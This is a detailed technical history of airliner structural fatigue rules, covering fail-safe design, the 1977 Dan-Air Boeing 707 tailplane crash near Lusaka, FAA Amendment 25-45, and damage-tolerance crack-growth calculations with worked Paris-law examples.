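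On 24 September 1970 an Aer Lingus Boeing 707 flying out of London suddenly lost cabin pressure. A frame in the main cargo door had broken from fatigue, and the skin had cracked for 40 inches along the upper hinge line. The crack stopped and the aircraft survived. The investigation never established why the frame had cracked. Engineers had apparently left the cargo door out of the 707's fatigue test in the 1950s, so a safe-life calculation based on that test would not have covered it. The crack had spread across about four bays, because the door's frames were only 10 inches apart, about half the usual spacing. The neighbouring frames also had fatigue cracks, so the aircraft may have had less reserve strength than its survival suggests.

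On 25 July 2008 a Qantas Boeing 747 with 346 passengers was cruising at 29,000 feet when an explosion blew a large hole in the lower right side of its fuselage, just forward of the wing. The crew descended to 10,000 feet and landed at Manila, and nobody was hurt. Australian investigators later confirmed that an oxygen bottle in the cargo hold had burst. The fuselage survived because Boeing had designed it to withstand the loss of a large area of skin and frame, though not specifically from a bursting oxygen bottle.

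The advocates' second argument is that inspectors of a fail-safe structure only have to find damage large enough to see, such as a severed frame with the skin torn on both sides. The U.S. Air Force accepts as evidence damage that ground crews may see as they walk round the aircraft between flights or during a scheduled visual check. It also accepts a malfunction that alerts the crew, such as a loss of cabin pressure or a fuel leak like those from the KC-135's broken panels. If inspectors miss a small crack in a fail-safe structure, they have another chance to find the damage after the part breaks, whereas missing one in a single load path can be fatal.

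Tiffany and colleagues add that inspectors may grow complacent when they check the same places year after year and find nothing. The Air Force bulletin calls fail-safe design the preferred concept and the only one that protects against every form of damage an aircraft may meet. Tiffany helped to draft the original 2008 version, so this endorsement is not independent.

### The count of forty

Tiffany and colleagues say that fail-safe design undoubtedly prevented an untold number of catastrophes, and they cite about 40 from their collection of accidents and incidents. The cases they cite add up to 42.

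| Cause of damage | Aircraft | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly made fastener holes | KC-135 tankers | 28 |
| Engine fragments | Airliners of several types, 1971 to 2007 | 6 |
| Bird strikes | MD-88, 767, C-130 | 3 |
| Ground equipment | MD-80, 747 | 2 |
| Maintenance damage | 727 | 1 |
| Unexplained frame fatigue | Aer Lingus 707 | 1 |
| Burst oxygen bottle | Qantas 747 | 1 |

This is a generous way to count disasters averted. Two-thirds of the cases come from one type of aircraft with an unusually brittle wing alloy, and in half of those the panel did not break completely. One of the engine failures happened to a 767 during a test run on the ground, when the aircraft could not have crashed. Nobody can know how many of the others would have ended in disaster without redundancy. But the collection also leaves out most of the engine failures that airliners survived.

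The comparison with single load paths is more persuasive than the total. Manufacturing flaws started the cracks in both the KC-135 and the F-111, but no tanker was lost to the 28 running cracks, while one bad fitting destroyed an F-111. The aircraft differed in many other ways, but the broken panels show why the tankers survived.

Even a structure designed to survive damage from any cause can survive only damage up to a certain size. The FAA says a damaged structure may have to survive runway debris, accidental damage to the skin and small access covers that come off in flight, but it warns that no such design will withstand all of them in every case. Bombs are a clear example of the limit. Tiffany and colleagues report 42 bomb explosions aboard aircraft in flight between 1971 and 1996, of which 17 aircraft survived. Those figures do not separate fail-safe aircraft from others or small bombs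 from large ones, so they are weak evidence of how much the structure helped.

Redundant structure also cannot protect an aircraft's other systems. In 1989 a fragment from a DC-10's engine cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems where they ran through the same eight-inch-wide passage. The crew lost normal control and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa.

A more basic weakness of the 1956 rule was that it set the load the remaining structure had to carry, but not for how many flights. When a cabin skin flaps open, the crew knows at once and lands within the hour. But a broken spar chord inside a tailplane causes no pressure loss or fuel leak, and one on a Boeing 707 went unnoticed for about 100 flights before the tailplane came off near Lusaka in 1977.

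## The 1977 Lusaka crash and the 1978 rule

On 14 May 1977 G-BEBP, a Boeing 707 belonging to the British airline Dan-Air, was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in daylight and good weather with cargo from London. About 25 seconds after the crew set the flaps for landing, the right half of the tailplane came off. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, two miles short of the runway, and all six people on board died.

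Zambia handed the inquiry to Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch. In *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, its inspector, Wilkinson (1979), attributed the crash to metal fatigue combined with "inadequate failsafe design" in the tailplane's rear spar.

A tailplane pushes down in flight to stop the aircraft's nose from dropping. Losing half of that push did not fully explain how violently G-BEBP pitched down. Wilkinson worked out that the right tailplane pulled the elevator linkage to its limit as it tore away. The lopsided load then twisted the left tailplane and broke the screw jack that held its angle, so the left tailplane swung far outside its normal range and drove the nose down. The aircraft hit the ground about five seconds after the tailplane failed, with its nose 10 degrees past the vertical.

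### How Boeing strengthened the tailplane

The tailplane's rear spar carries about 95% of its load into the fuselage, according to the FAA. Because the tailplane pushes down, its top surface stretches, which makes the spar's top chord the part most exposed to fatigue.

The rear spar on early 707s had a top chord and a bottom chord, with a thin plate called a web between them. Each chord ended in a lug, a ring through which a pin joined the tailplane to the structure inside the fuselage. To show that this design was fail-safe, Boeing fitted a special top pin that broke under the full test load. The front spar took over and the tailplane held. In a separate fatigue test, the top chord cracked only after 240,000 simulated flights.

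The later 707-300 needed a larger tailplane, and the loads on it were too high for a two-chord spar to survive the loss of its top chord. Boeing therefore added a third chord halfway up the spar. A beam stretches or shortens little at mid-height when it bends, and Boeing fitted the new chord's pin loosely, so the chord carried almost no load in normal flight. Fatigue would not have weakened it by the time the top chord failed.

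Flight tests then showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, which impaired the aircraft's response to the elevator. Boeing doubled the aluminium skin on the underside near the root and replaced the top skin there with stainless steel. The stiffer steel took more of the load, which passed through the fasteners joining the skin to the top chord. Boeing expected higher fastener loads and had specified steel fasteners. Larger fasteners would have left too little metal between the holes and the edge of the chord.

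Boeing made this change after completing the main stress analysis. Since it was certifying the tailplane as fail-safe, it rechecked only the static strength, which the steel had improved. Wilkinson concluded that nobody realised the change would significantly reduce the fatigue strength.

Boeing did not test the new tailplane for fatigue or for its ability to survive a broken chord, and neither American nor British rules required it to. The FAA certified the design on calculations and on results from the two-chord tail. British regulators based their approval on the American one, but also required that a cracked structure withstand limit load and that Boeing submit an inspection programme. They did not ask for a test either, so their approval depended on the same calculations of how the damaged tailplane would behave.

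### The crack at the eleventh hole

Metallurgists at Farnborough and Boeing examined the broken chord independently. The crack had started at the upper edge of the 11th fastener hole, about 36 centimetres outboard of the lug's pin. G-BEBP had made 16,723 flights, and the crack had been growing for about 7,200 of them, so it began after roughly 9,500 flights. The earlier tailplane had lasted 25 times as long in its fatigue test.

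For most of that time the crack lengthened by about a millimetre every 125 flights. When it had crossed about 60% of the chord's exposed top surface, its front inside the metal jumped 21 millimetres in one flight, stopped, and then resumed growing at its old rate. After further jumps the chord broke completely. Howard (1986), in *Fracture of an Aircraft Horizontal Stabilizer*, later used the investigators' data to estimate the chord's toughness and the load that moved elsewhere when the crack stopped after the 21-millimetre jump.

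The position of the crack puzzled the investigators at first, because the chord tapers smoothly there and the fasteners nearer the root carried more load. They found the explanation in the undamaged left tailplane. The inner fasteners had carried so much load that they bent and stretched their holes in the skin, which relieved the stress before a crack could form. By about the 11th hole, the load was just too small to deform the metal but, combined with the bending stress in the spar, still enough to start a crack and keep it growing. The crack therefore formed just beyond the stretched holes.

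Boeing's fatigue analysis had also missed a source of load. Flight tests after the crash showed that when a pilot raised the speed brakes after touchdown, the tailplane shook about five times a second, with peaks at 80% of the highest load of a typical flight. Shaking throughout a 20-second landing roll, for example, would add about 100 large load cycles to a flight. Wilkinson cited these loads as the reason the crack grew faster than expected.

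Operators then inspected the 521 aircraft with the same type of tailplane and found cracks in the rear spars of 38 of them, or 7%. Four of the 38 needed new chords. According to the FAA, three of these aircraft had cracked at the 11th hole, and the cracks in the fleet ranged from the 2nd hole to the 21st. The F-111 had crashed because of one flawed fitting, but the tailplane's problem came from the design. G-BEBP's metal met its specification, and the investigators found no manufacturing fault that would explain the failure.

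### Cutting the top chord

A broken top chord should not have brought the aircraft down, because the centre chord was there to take over its load. To find out why the centre chord failed to do so, Boeing mounted two tailplanes from retired 707s, each with about 20,000 landings, in a test rig. It ran four tests to measure stresses, then five with damaged structure.

| Damage | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
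| Top attachment pin removed | 67% of the gust load | No damage |
| First ten skin fasteners removed | Normal approach, landing flap | No damage |
| Top chord cut where G-BEBP's had broken | Normal approach, landing flap | Fasteners inboard of the cut failed at 87% of the load, and the upper web tore at 100% |
| Same tailplane, unrepaired | Approach with sudden full up elevator | Upper web tore through its full depth |
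| Same tailplane, unrepaired | 80% of the gust load | Front and rear spars broke |

The test without the pin closely matched the failure that Boeing had analysed for certification, and the tailplane passed. Boeing had assumed that the lug was the worst place for a break. This was true of the two-chord spar, which lost almost all its bending stiffness wherever the top chord broke.

The three-chord spar was different because it was supposed to keep carrying most of the bending load itself after its top chord broke. Boeing calculated the strength of the centre chord, the lower web and the bottom chord as if nothing else remained. But when the top chord broke at the 11th hole, a stump stayed attached to the lug. In the tests, about 30% of the bending load travelled into the centre chord, as predicted, and then back up through the web into the stump.

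This happened because load divides between parallel paths in proportion to their stiffness. In the simplest model, two springs side by side, a 30% share means the path through the stump was three-sevenths as stiff as the path through the rest of the spar. Boeing's calculation had in effect put that ratio at zero. The stump was short and deep, and it was braced against the centre chord by thick plates, which Boeing had added to carry load into the centre chord if the top lug failed. The centre chord's loose pin protected it from fatigue but also made the path through the centre chord less stiff. Both precautions therefore contributed to the failure when the top chord broke on the other side of the plates.

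As the load moved back up, it pulled the top flange away from the centre chord. Making such a chord by pushing metal through a die leaves it weaker across its length than along it. A crack ran along the base of the flange, then turned down and cut through the centre chord, and the remaining structure failed. The fracture closely resembled the one in the wreckage.

The test tailplane broke at a bending load about 35% higher than the load in a steady landing approach. G-BEBP's damaged spar may have had a smaller margin, because new fatigue cracks had started in its centre chord and the rib at the tailplane's root was already broken. Wilkinson estimated that moving the elevator up could have raised the load to as much as 25% above the test failure load. So the damaged tailplane could survive many ordinary landings and then break during another.

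### A hundred flights to find a broken chord

The small cracks in the centre chord and the root rib also helped to date the break, because the stresses that caused them would not have existed while the top chord was whole. The loads after the break were irregular, so Wilkinson could only estimate that the aircraft had probably made up to 100 flights with the top chord broken.

Boeing recommended a routine inspection called a C check every 1,800 flying hours, which Tiffany and colleagues convert to about 630 flights. If the chord was equally likely to break at any point between checks, even an inspector who never missed a broken chord would have caught about one in six within 100 flights of the break.

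G-BEBP had its last C check 176 flights before the crash, when the chord was probably cracked but still in one piece. The next was more than 1,100 flying hours away. The check involved looking at the outside of the tailplane, and Boeing allowed 24 minutes for this and a few other items on each side. After the crash, inspectors who knew exactly where to look could see partial cracks in other aircraft. Wilkinson judged that anyone else would find such cracks practically impossible to see, even with a dye that seeps into them.

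Boeing also recommended a closer internal inspection, but only of a quarter of the fleet every 21,000 hours. Dan-Air had shortened the period to 14,000 hours. If Dan-Air chose a different quarter each time, each aircraft would go 56,000 hours between inspections, and G-BEBP had flown only 47,621 hours when it crashed. Dan-Air's C check schedule also left out Boeing's reference to the rear spar. Wilkinson thought the omission probably made no difference, because the check Boeing recommended could not have found the crack in time either.

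Wilkinson therefore concluded that the tailplane was not fail-safe. Once the top chord had broken, the spare structure had a limited life, like any safe-life part, and inspection would usually come too late.

The crash also weakened an argument that airlines and manufacturers often made against fixed service lives, which was that experience across a fleet would reveal problems in a fail-safe aircraft before they became dangerous. Bent fasteners were widespread on the 707-300, and someone had replaced several on G-BEBP with weaker ones without recording why. But loose or bent fasteners are common on airliners and rarely dangerous, so mechanics had no reason to report them to Boeing. A report might have led Boeing to the fatigue problem, but it would not have revealed that the centre chord would not work as intended.

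Four days after the crash, the FAA issued its first inspection order, which required one visual check of the chord. On 27 May it ordered operators to check for cracks using dye or eddy currents, which are electric currents in the metal that a crack disturbs. In July it required a better eddy-current method and a repeat inspection. A later order required an inspection within 175 flights and then every 375 flights. G-BEBP's crack took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed top of the chord, so this schedule would have given inspectors nine chances to find it. In 1979 the FAA ordered operators to add a fourth chord to the spar.

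### The Avro 748 and the start of the review

Thirteen months before Lusaka, another supposedly fail-safe aircraft broke up. On 14 April 1976 an Avro 748, a twin-engined propeller airliner, was carrying staff of Argentina's state oil company when its right wing came off at about 4,000 feet. All 34 people on board died. According to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, the aircraft had made 24,130 flights.

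Hawker Siddeley had divided the lower wing skin into several planks to make it fail-safe. It had also riveted reinforcing plates to the outside of the skin near the engine. As the wing bent, the plates had to stretch with the skin, which put loads on the rivets that the designers had not allowed for. Fatigue cracks grew from a row of rivet holes hidden under the plates.

Tiffany and colleagues say the design broke the 1956 rule, which required a partial failure to be obvious, and that nobody had considered that neighbouring planks might crack together. The official investigators blamed the manufacturer's inspection programme for being too imprecise to find the cracks in time. In both accidents, the designers had provided spare structure but no reliable way of finding the damage that would make it necessary.

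On 18 November 1976, seven months after the Avro crash, the FAA announced a review of its fatigue rules for large transport aircraft and invited proposals. It held a conference on them in Arlington, Virginia, from 15 to 17 March 1977. G-BEBP crashed two months later. The review led to Amendment 25-45, which came into force on 1 December 1978.

Lusaka therefore did not start the review, although accounts of the rule often give it the leading part. In its history of the accident, the FAA says many people consider it the "final catalyst" and acknowledges that discussions were already under way. Tiffany and colleagues credit the Avro and Lusaka crashes together. Only the Avro crash came early enough to have prompted the review, and the evidence that it did is mainly the order of events and Tiffany and colleagues' account. In its 1978 guidance, the FAA attributed the review to advances in fatigue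 and fail-safe evaluation and did not mention an accident. Dougherty (1978), in *Recognition of Damage*, also cited accumulated service experience. The Air Force had required damage tolerance in its own aircraft since 1974, so the idea was already available. Lusaka probably made it harder to argue for leaving the fail-safe option as it was.

### What Amendment 25-45 required

The main change was that manufacturers could no longer treat redundancy and inspection separately. The FAA's published text of the rule in force in 1980 differs from the 1956 version in several ways.

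| | 1956 rule | 1978 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Safe life or fail-safe, at the manufacturer's choice | Damage tolerance, or safe life where that is impractical |
| Damage | Failure of one principal structural element | Probable fatigue, corrosion and accidental damage, including cracks at several sites where the design makes them likely |
| Load on damaged structure | 80% of limit load, times 1.15 for shock | Limit load |
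| Evidence | Analysis, tests or both | Analysis supported by test evidence |
| Inspections | Recommended in an appendix | Compulsory where needed to prevent catastrophic failure |

The size of the damage assumed in the analysis now had to match what inspectors could detect and how fast it would grow afterwards. Boeing had assumed that the 707 could fly with its top chord completely broken until the next C check. Under the new rule, it would have had to show that the rest of the spar could carry limit load until someone found the break. Separately, the rule required that an aircraft be able to complete its flight after sudden damage from a four-pound bird or pieces of a failed engine.

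Some of the FAA's guidance fits the Lusaka failure closely. The FAA told engineers to simulate damage where it would put the most stress on neighbouring parts and where inspectors would struggle to see it. The rule also called for further investigation if a failure significantly changed the structure's stiffness. The 707's rear spar kept only a quarter of its bending stiffness after the top chord and upper web broke.

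But the rule did not fully exclude the method Boeing had used to certify the tailplane, because the guidance still allowed a manufacturer to show damage tolerance through "quantitative relationships with structure already verified as damage tolerant". A company could use this method properly and still carry over an assumption that no longer held, as Boeing did about the lug. Wilkinson recommended that whenever a design had changed significantly, the authorities and the manufacturer should critically assess whether the old data still applied.

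Tiffany and colleagues criticise the amendment for ignoring damage to adjacent structure, for not requiring the damaged aircraft to stay strong enough for a period of unrepaired use, and for not requiring a full-scale fatigue test. Much of the first two complaints is addressed in the amendment, which covers damage at multiple sites and ties residual strength to detection, and in the guidance, which mentions failures in adjacent parts after load has moved. Their complaint about testing is sound, because "test evidence" could mean much less than cycling a complete airframe until it cracked.

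They also argue that the FAA accidentally dropped the explicit requirement for fail-safe design, against the intentions of the industry committee that oversaw the change. The guidance applied the new evaluation to single load paths as well as multiple ones, so a manufacturer could comply with a single member if cracks in it grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. They write that some people at the FAA justified this by pointing to Lusaka. The accident is weak support for that view, because G-BEBP probably flew for up to 100 flights on its spare chord and would have crashed without one when the top chord broke. The missing safeguard was an inspection within those flights, which the new rule could have required while still requiring a spare load path.

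### Older aircraft

According to AviationPros' *Aging Aircraft*, the amendment applied only to new types for which manufacturers sought approval after 5 October 1978. It did not directly affect aircraft already in service, so the 707 and every other airliner then flying could continue under the rules in force when the FAA first certified them.

On 6 May 1981 the FAA published Advisory Circular 91-56, which explained how to extend the approach to existing large transport aircraft. Manufacturers would review an older design, identify where cracks could become dangerous, and list extra inspections in a supplemental structural inspection document. Wilkinson had recommended something similar in 1979, a thorough review of each type after some years in service, using fleet experience and current design knowledge.

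An advisory circular does not bind operators, but from the 1980s the FAA made these programmes mandatory for most large transports, according to its 2007 rule *Airworthiness standards*. The 1978 amendment also did not specify when the first inspection should take place. The FAA (1998) cited the need for criteria on this as one reason for revising the rule again.

The extra inspections could protect an old aircraft only if engineers could predict where its cracks would start and how fast they would grow, accurately enough to send an inspector there in time.

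## Damage tolerance: assuming the crack is already there

Engineers who design for damage tolerance treat each critical part of an aircraft as cracked from its first flight. They calculate how long the crack would take to become dangerous and schedule several inspections before then. TU Delft's lecture *Design philosophies* says this shifted the emphasis from estimating how long a structure lasts to analysing how damage grows in it.

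### Choosing the places and the flaw

A damage-tolerance evaluation starts with a list of principal structural elements. A 1996 draft circular in the FAA's *General Structures Harmonization Working Group Task 5* gives typical examples, including spar caps, skin splices, control-surface hinges, pressure bulkheads, cockpit window posts, door latches and engine mounts. Engineers then use stress calculations, strain-gauge surveys, fatigue tests and the service record of similar structures to choose the points on each element where damage is most likely to start. They also include places prone to corrosion and places that ground vehicles might hit, such as the skin near a door.

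Next they decide whether inspectors can check each part. According to TU Delft, a part that inspectors cannot check has to go back to the safe-life approach. If inspectors can check the part and several members share its load, the design is in effect fail-safe with inspections added. If a single member carries the load, the manufacturer has to guarantee that damage will grow very slowly.

Engineers then assume a flaw at each point. The Air Force could not predict every kind of manufacturing defect, so in the early 1970s it and an industry committee agreed to let one standard flaw represent them all, as Tiffany and colleagues describe. This was a crack 0.05 inch (1.27 mm) long at the corner of a fastener hole. For metal away from holes, the Air Force assumed a surface flaw, for example one 0.125 inch deep. Manufacturers could use a different size if they could justify it.

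The U.S. Air Force made damage tolerance a formal requirement in July 1974, in specification MIL-A-83444. The standard assumed flaw represents the kind found in a rare bad part, which engineers call a rogue flaw. For the worst flaw expected from normal manufacturing, the Air Force uses a corner crack of only 0.01 inch.

### How fast the crack grows

Engineers write the swing in stress intensity K over one flight as ΔK. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris proposed that ΔK largely determines how far a crack advances in each cycle. His formula, the Paris law, is

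da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth of a (half the crack's length) per cycle. C and m are constants for the alloy, which laboratories find by growing cracks in small specimens and plotting growth per cycle against ΔK on logarithmic axes. Over a wide range the points lie close to a straight line with slope m. If m is 3, a typical value for aluminium, doubling the stress makes a crack grow eight times as fast.

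Suppose each flight takes a wide, flat sheet from zero stress to 100 megapascals (MPa). That is about 14,500 psi, close to the hoop stress in the Comet and DC-8 cabins. Let C be 10⁻¹⁰, with growth in metres and K in MPa√m, and let m be 3. Let the toughness be 60 MPa√m, which is about a tenth lower than the toughness of 60 in the earlier examples because the unit is smaller. These are round figures for illustration. The critical crack size is

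a = (1/π)(60/100)² = 0.115 metre

so the sheet breaks when the crack is about 23 cm long. When a is 1.27 mm, ΔK is 6.3 and a grows by only 0.000025 mm per flight. At 10 mm the crack grows 22 times as fast, and just before the sheet breaks it grows more than 800 times as fast.

To find how many flights the crack takes to grow from one size to another, engineers add up the flights needed for each tiny step. For a flat sheet with m = 3, the sum (an integral) is

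N = [2/(Cσ³π^1.5)] × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂)

σ is the stress range, a₁ the starting size and a₂ the final size. With these figures the first bracket is about 3,590. For growth from 1.27 mm to the critical size, the second bracket is 28.1 − 2.95, so the crack takes about 90,000 flights to become critical. It takes about 65,000 flights to reach a = 10 mm, but only about 4,400 for its final doubling in size.

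A tougher alloy therefore adds little time. Doubling the toughness makes the critical crack four times as long, but the crack grows so fast by then that the sheet lasts only about 5,000 more flights.

Real cracks do not follow the formula exactly. A fastener hole raises the stress around a small crack at its edge, so the crack grows faster at first, and 90,000 flights would be an overestimate for the Air Force's corner crack in this sheet. A severe gust can slow growth for a while by stretching the metal ahead of the crack tip. The crack in G-BEBP's tailplane grew at a nearly steady rate for most of its life, although the formula predicts acceleration. Neighbouring parts probably took over some of the load as the chord weakened. Engineers use correction factors for such effects and check the results against tests.

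### Setting the inspection interval

Suppose inspectors can reliably find the crack once a reaches 10 mm. The formula gives 3,590 × (10 − 2.95), or about 25,000 flights, before the crack becomes critical. Engineers usually want at least two or three inspections in that period. Dividing it by 3 gives an inspection every 8,400 flights, so inspectors have three chances to find the crack no matter when it reaches 10 mm.

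The extra checks allow for inspectors missing a crack and for errors in the calculation. The FAA lets manufacturers use average material properties to calculate crack growth, so a crack will grow faster than estimated in roughly half of all parts, even if everything else is right.

Better inspection gains more time than tougher metal. If inspectors could reliably find the crack at 5 mm, they would have about 40,000 flights and could check every 13,400. Doubling the toughness would give them only about 31,000 flights.

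Stress has the largest effect. If it doubles to 200 MPa, a crack grows from detectable to critical in about 1,800 flights instead of 25,000, because it grows eight times as fast at any given length and the critical size falls from 115 mm to 29 mm. Inspectors would then have to check the sheet about every 600 flights. If nobody knew about the extra stress and inspectors kept checking every 8,400 flights, nearly four out of five cracks would go from detectable to critical between two checks.

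The factor of 3 allows for smaller errors. In this example, the real stress can be up to about 36% higher than the estimate before a crack can grow to failure between inspections. The peak stress at the edge of the Comet's windows exceeded De Havilland's average figure for the stress near the corners by more than that, so inspections at an interval based on the average could have missed the cracks altogether.

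The same calculation can show how long a fail-safe structure may fly with a broken member. The U.S. Air Force assumes a small flaw in the neighbouring member and calculates how it grows under the extra load. Ground crews must look for the break at least once before the flaw would become critical. Suppose a broken member raises the stress in the next one from 100 to 200 MPa. With the figures above, a 0.01-inch flaw in a new aircraft would take about 25,000 flights to become critical. On the 707 that crashed near Lusaka, the spare structure probably lasted no more than about 100 flights.

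### The Air Force and civil versions

The Air Force fixed the size of the assumed flaw in advance, whereas the 1978 civil rule tied it to what inspectors could detect. The civil method therefore set the interval between repeat inspections but not the time of the first one.

| | Air Force | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Starting flaw | Standard size, unless the manufacturer justifies another | No fixed size in the 1978 rule |
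| First inspection | Often half the time the flaw takes to become critical | Not specified in 1978 |
| Spare load paths | Optional, with little reward for providing them | Optional, but "high priority" in the FAA's 1998 guidance |
| Parts unsuited to the method | Proof tests in at least one case | Safe life, for example for landing gear |

In the worked example, half the time the crack takes to reach the critical size is 45,000 flights. Tiffany and colleagues call it a gross oversimplification to reduce the Air Force's method to this rule, because the method does not always use the standard flaw. For titanium castings in the F-22 fighter, the largest flaws that engineers considered probable were much bigger than the standard one.

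According to TAMCSWG's *Recommendation Report to FAA* (2018), the FAA later required manufacturers to use fracture mechanics to set the time of the first inspection for single load paths and for redundant structure where a failure would stay hidden. TAMCSWG, the Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group, was a committee of manufacturers and airlines, with an FAA member, that advised the agency. The FAA's 2011 guidance, *AC 25.571-1D*, still allows safe life where damage tolerance is impracticable.

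MIL-A-83444 allowed manufacturers to either make a structure fail-safe or rely on slow crack growth. The second option required no spare member, but inspectors had to find and repair any defect before it became critical. The Air Force concentrated on this option because most combat aircraft had many single load paths. It also required nearly the same crack-growth calculations for redundant structures, so manufacturers had little to gain by adding a spare member.

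The U.S. Air Force now says this approach had "unintended consequences". Although some manufacturers built in redundancy, for example to survive battle damage, none has designed and certified an aircraft under the fail-safe option. Since 2008 the Air Force has tried to encourage that option. It accepts visual inspections for fail-safe structure and reserves specialised methods for critical places without redundancy.

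### Putting a limit on an unknown flaw

The F-111 exposed a weakness in safe-life design, which is that a long test of a sound part provides little evidence about a flawed one. Damage tolerance addresses this by assuming that the part is already cracked. It does not matter whether the crack came from a drill, a forging defect or a dropped tool, as long as engineers know that the real flaw is no worse than the assumed one and how fast it will grow.

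In the worked example, a 0.01-inch flaw would take about 215,000 flights to become critical and a 0.05-inch flaw about 90,000. Inspections based on the larger flaw protect parts with either flaw, and mechanics only have to repair or replace the parts that crack. Under safe life, operators would have to scrap every part early enough to protect against the worst one.

The method can also work when the dangerous flaw is too small for inspectors to find reliably, as it was in the F-111's steel fittings. The Air Force chilled the airframes, which makes this kind of steel less tough, and loaded them on the ground. A part with a flaw above a certain size would break in this cold proof test, so a part that survived had no flaw that large.

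Suppose the cold reduces the toughness by 20% and the test applies the highest stress expected in flight. Critical size is proportional to the square of toughness, so the largest flaw that can survive the test is 0.8², or 64%, of the critical size in flight. Engineers then calculate how long a flaw of that size would take to become critical. The Air Force at first repeated the test every 1,500 flight hours, then extended the interval to 3,000 after revising its estimates of crack growth and of how crews used the aircraft.

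Tiffany and colleagues say that structural losses of military aircraft fell greatly after the 1974 changes and that 35 years of success support keeping the standard flaw. They cite 37 Air Force aircraft lost to structural failure outside combat since 1972, about 16 of them (44%) because of fatigue. In 1958, the Air Force lost five B-47s in about a month, most of them to fatigue. The decline is encouraging, but this comparison does not adjust for flying hours, and tougher alloys and better records of flight loads probably helped too.

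Damage tolerance relies on real flaws being no worse than the standard flaw that engineers assume. The Air Force long thought it inconceivable that a corrosion pit could grow into a dangerous crack faster than the standard flaw. Tiffany and colleagues say engineers should reconsider this when they have scheduled the first inspection later because of cold-working, which slows crack growth at holes. Cold-working might not slow a crack that starts from corrosion in the same way. Accidents can also cause damage larger than the standard flaw. Tiffany and colleagues therefore want to keep the standard flaw but recommend that manufacturers make new aircraft fail-safe wherever possible.

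### Was the omission an oversight?

Their main objection to the civil rule is that Amendment 25-45 dropped the explicit requirement for redundancy, which they say was inadvertent. Some of the FAA's wording supports this. In the text in force in 1980, the FAA still headed the main paragraph "Damage-tolerance (fail-safe) evaluation", which suggests it thought the new evaluation covered both. It later wrote in guidance that damage tolerance included "the considerations historically associated with fail-safe design". TU Delft also says regulators did not intend the new approach to replace the older ones.

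But at least some FAA staff knew that a part without a backup could pass, since the original guidance covered single load paths. Tiffany and colleagues report what the industry committee intended, which may not be what the FAA intended.

In 1990, the FAA explained the difference between the two approaches in the preamble to Amendment 25-72. It wrote that fail-safe design lets cracks grow until they are obvious, while damage tolerance puts much more emphasis on inspections that find them earlier. Whatever had happened in 1978, the FAA's stated interpretation was now that manufacturers could include fail-safe features, but damage tolerance did not require them to consider the complete failure of an element.

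A manufacturer may therefore choose a part that breaks from a very small crack, provided that inspectors check it often enough. If no other part can carry the load, the aircraft's safety depends on engineers having listed the place where the crack forms and estimated the stress there correctly, and on inspectors finding the crack.

### The attempt to restore fail-safe design

In 1999 the Technical Oversight Group on Aging Aircraft (TOGAA), an expert group that advised the FAA and included Tiffany, tried to get an explicit fail-safe requirement into the rule. A joint American and European working group, which had been revising the fatigue rules since 1995, withdrew its draft that August and agreed to restore fail-safe requirements. AAWG (2017), a report by the Airworthiness Assurance Working Group of manufacturers, airlines and regulators, describes what happened next.

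In July 2003 the joint group proposed requiring manufacturers to show that a structure could carry its required loads after any single element failed completely. Where the structure had features to stop or greatly slow a crack, manufacturers could instead assume a partial failure between those features. For single load paths, the proposal relied on quality control, slow crack growth and a first inspection no later than halfway through the aircraft's planned service life.

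The guidance defined slow growth as a crack taking at least one planned service life to grow from detectable to critical. If an aircraft's planned life were 60,000 flights, the sheet in the worked example would fail this test, since its crack becomes critical in only 25,000. The designer would have to reduce the stress to about 77 MPa by making the sheet about 30% thicker. The rule was presumably meant in part to discourage designers from adding that much weight to avoid a second member.

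TOGAA opposed the proposal because it thought the requirement was too weak. The draft dropped the term "fail-safety", did not specify how long the damaged structure had to last without repair, and no longer used the rogue flaw to set the first inspection of single load paths. TOGAA also objected that the assumed damage was smaller than most large airliners could already survive. For a stiffened panel, the manufacturer would consider either one broken stiffener or a crack across one bay of skin, but not both together. Douglas had designed the DC-10 in the 1960s to survive a two-bay crack with the central frame broken.

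The joint group replied that manufacturers could not always design for the largest damage sizes, that even the old rule had never required them to, and that the proposal reflected the minimum manufacturers were already achieving. It also thought its task did not include setting a period of unrepaired use. TOGAA advised the FAA to keep the 1998 rule, which Tiffany and colleagues regard as implicitly requiring fail-safe design, and the FAA set the proposal aside.

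TOGAA's criticisms were reasonable, especially about flying with unrepaired damage, since the Lusaka tailplane had a spare member that did not last long enough. But rejecting the 2003 text left the rule with no explicit minimum. Although the minimum in that text was weak, it would have made manufacturers show that each redundant structure could survive the loss of one member, which the existing rule did not require.

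### Arguments over an explicit rule

The FAA again asked the industry about requiring some capacity to survive large damage, and *§ 25.571 Rulemaking* (2014) records the answers. Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier, Cessna, Lockheed Martin and the airline ANA supported the general concept. Cessna said the proposal would keep critical crack sizes "on the order of inches and not millimeters", which the existing rule did not guarantee. Boeing said that proving compliance would take a lot of work and would not make its aircraft safer than its own design standards already did.

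Learjet called the proposal "an answer to a question that no one is asking". KLM, the Dutch airline, argued that nobody can set a sensible requirement for unforeseen damage, because any choice of how much structure may fail is arbitrary. The choice is arbitrary, but a rule with an arbitrary number can still be useful. The 0.05-inch flaw is also a chosen figure standing for defects nobody can predict, so KLM's argument would count equally against it.

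Gulfstream made a better objection, that redundancy adds little safety if a failure stays hidden and no inspection will find it in time. It pointed to accidents in which fail-safe features had not protected the aircraft. But this is a reason to require both redundancy and inspections, as TOGAA wanted, rather than to leave redundancy optional.

British Airways asked whether anything that had happened in service showed the need for the rule. A lack of accidents would not settle the matter, because the large manufacturers say they already build in redundancy, and it could not show how safe airliners would be if a manufacturer stopped doing so. In the AAWG report, manufacturers accepted that a requirement might reduce the future risk of companies designing only to the minimum. Regulators, however, worried that a requirement weaker than current practice might encourage manufacturers to lower their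 standards.

The group voted on three options in March 2016. Nine members voted to change only the guidance, four to amend the fatigue rule, and one for a separate design rule. All four votes to amend the rule came from airlines, but four other airlines voted to change only the guidance.

A later compromise linked redundancy to a threat assessment, a study of the damage that an aircraft might meet. The more thorough the assessment, the less damage the structure would have to survive. This would have given up much of the value of fail-safe design, since a threat assessment would probably not have included the burst oxygen bottle that the Qantas 747 survived. One airline in the group argued that manufacturers should consider how well a structure slows cracks, however thorough the assessment.

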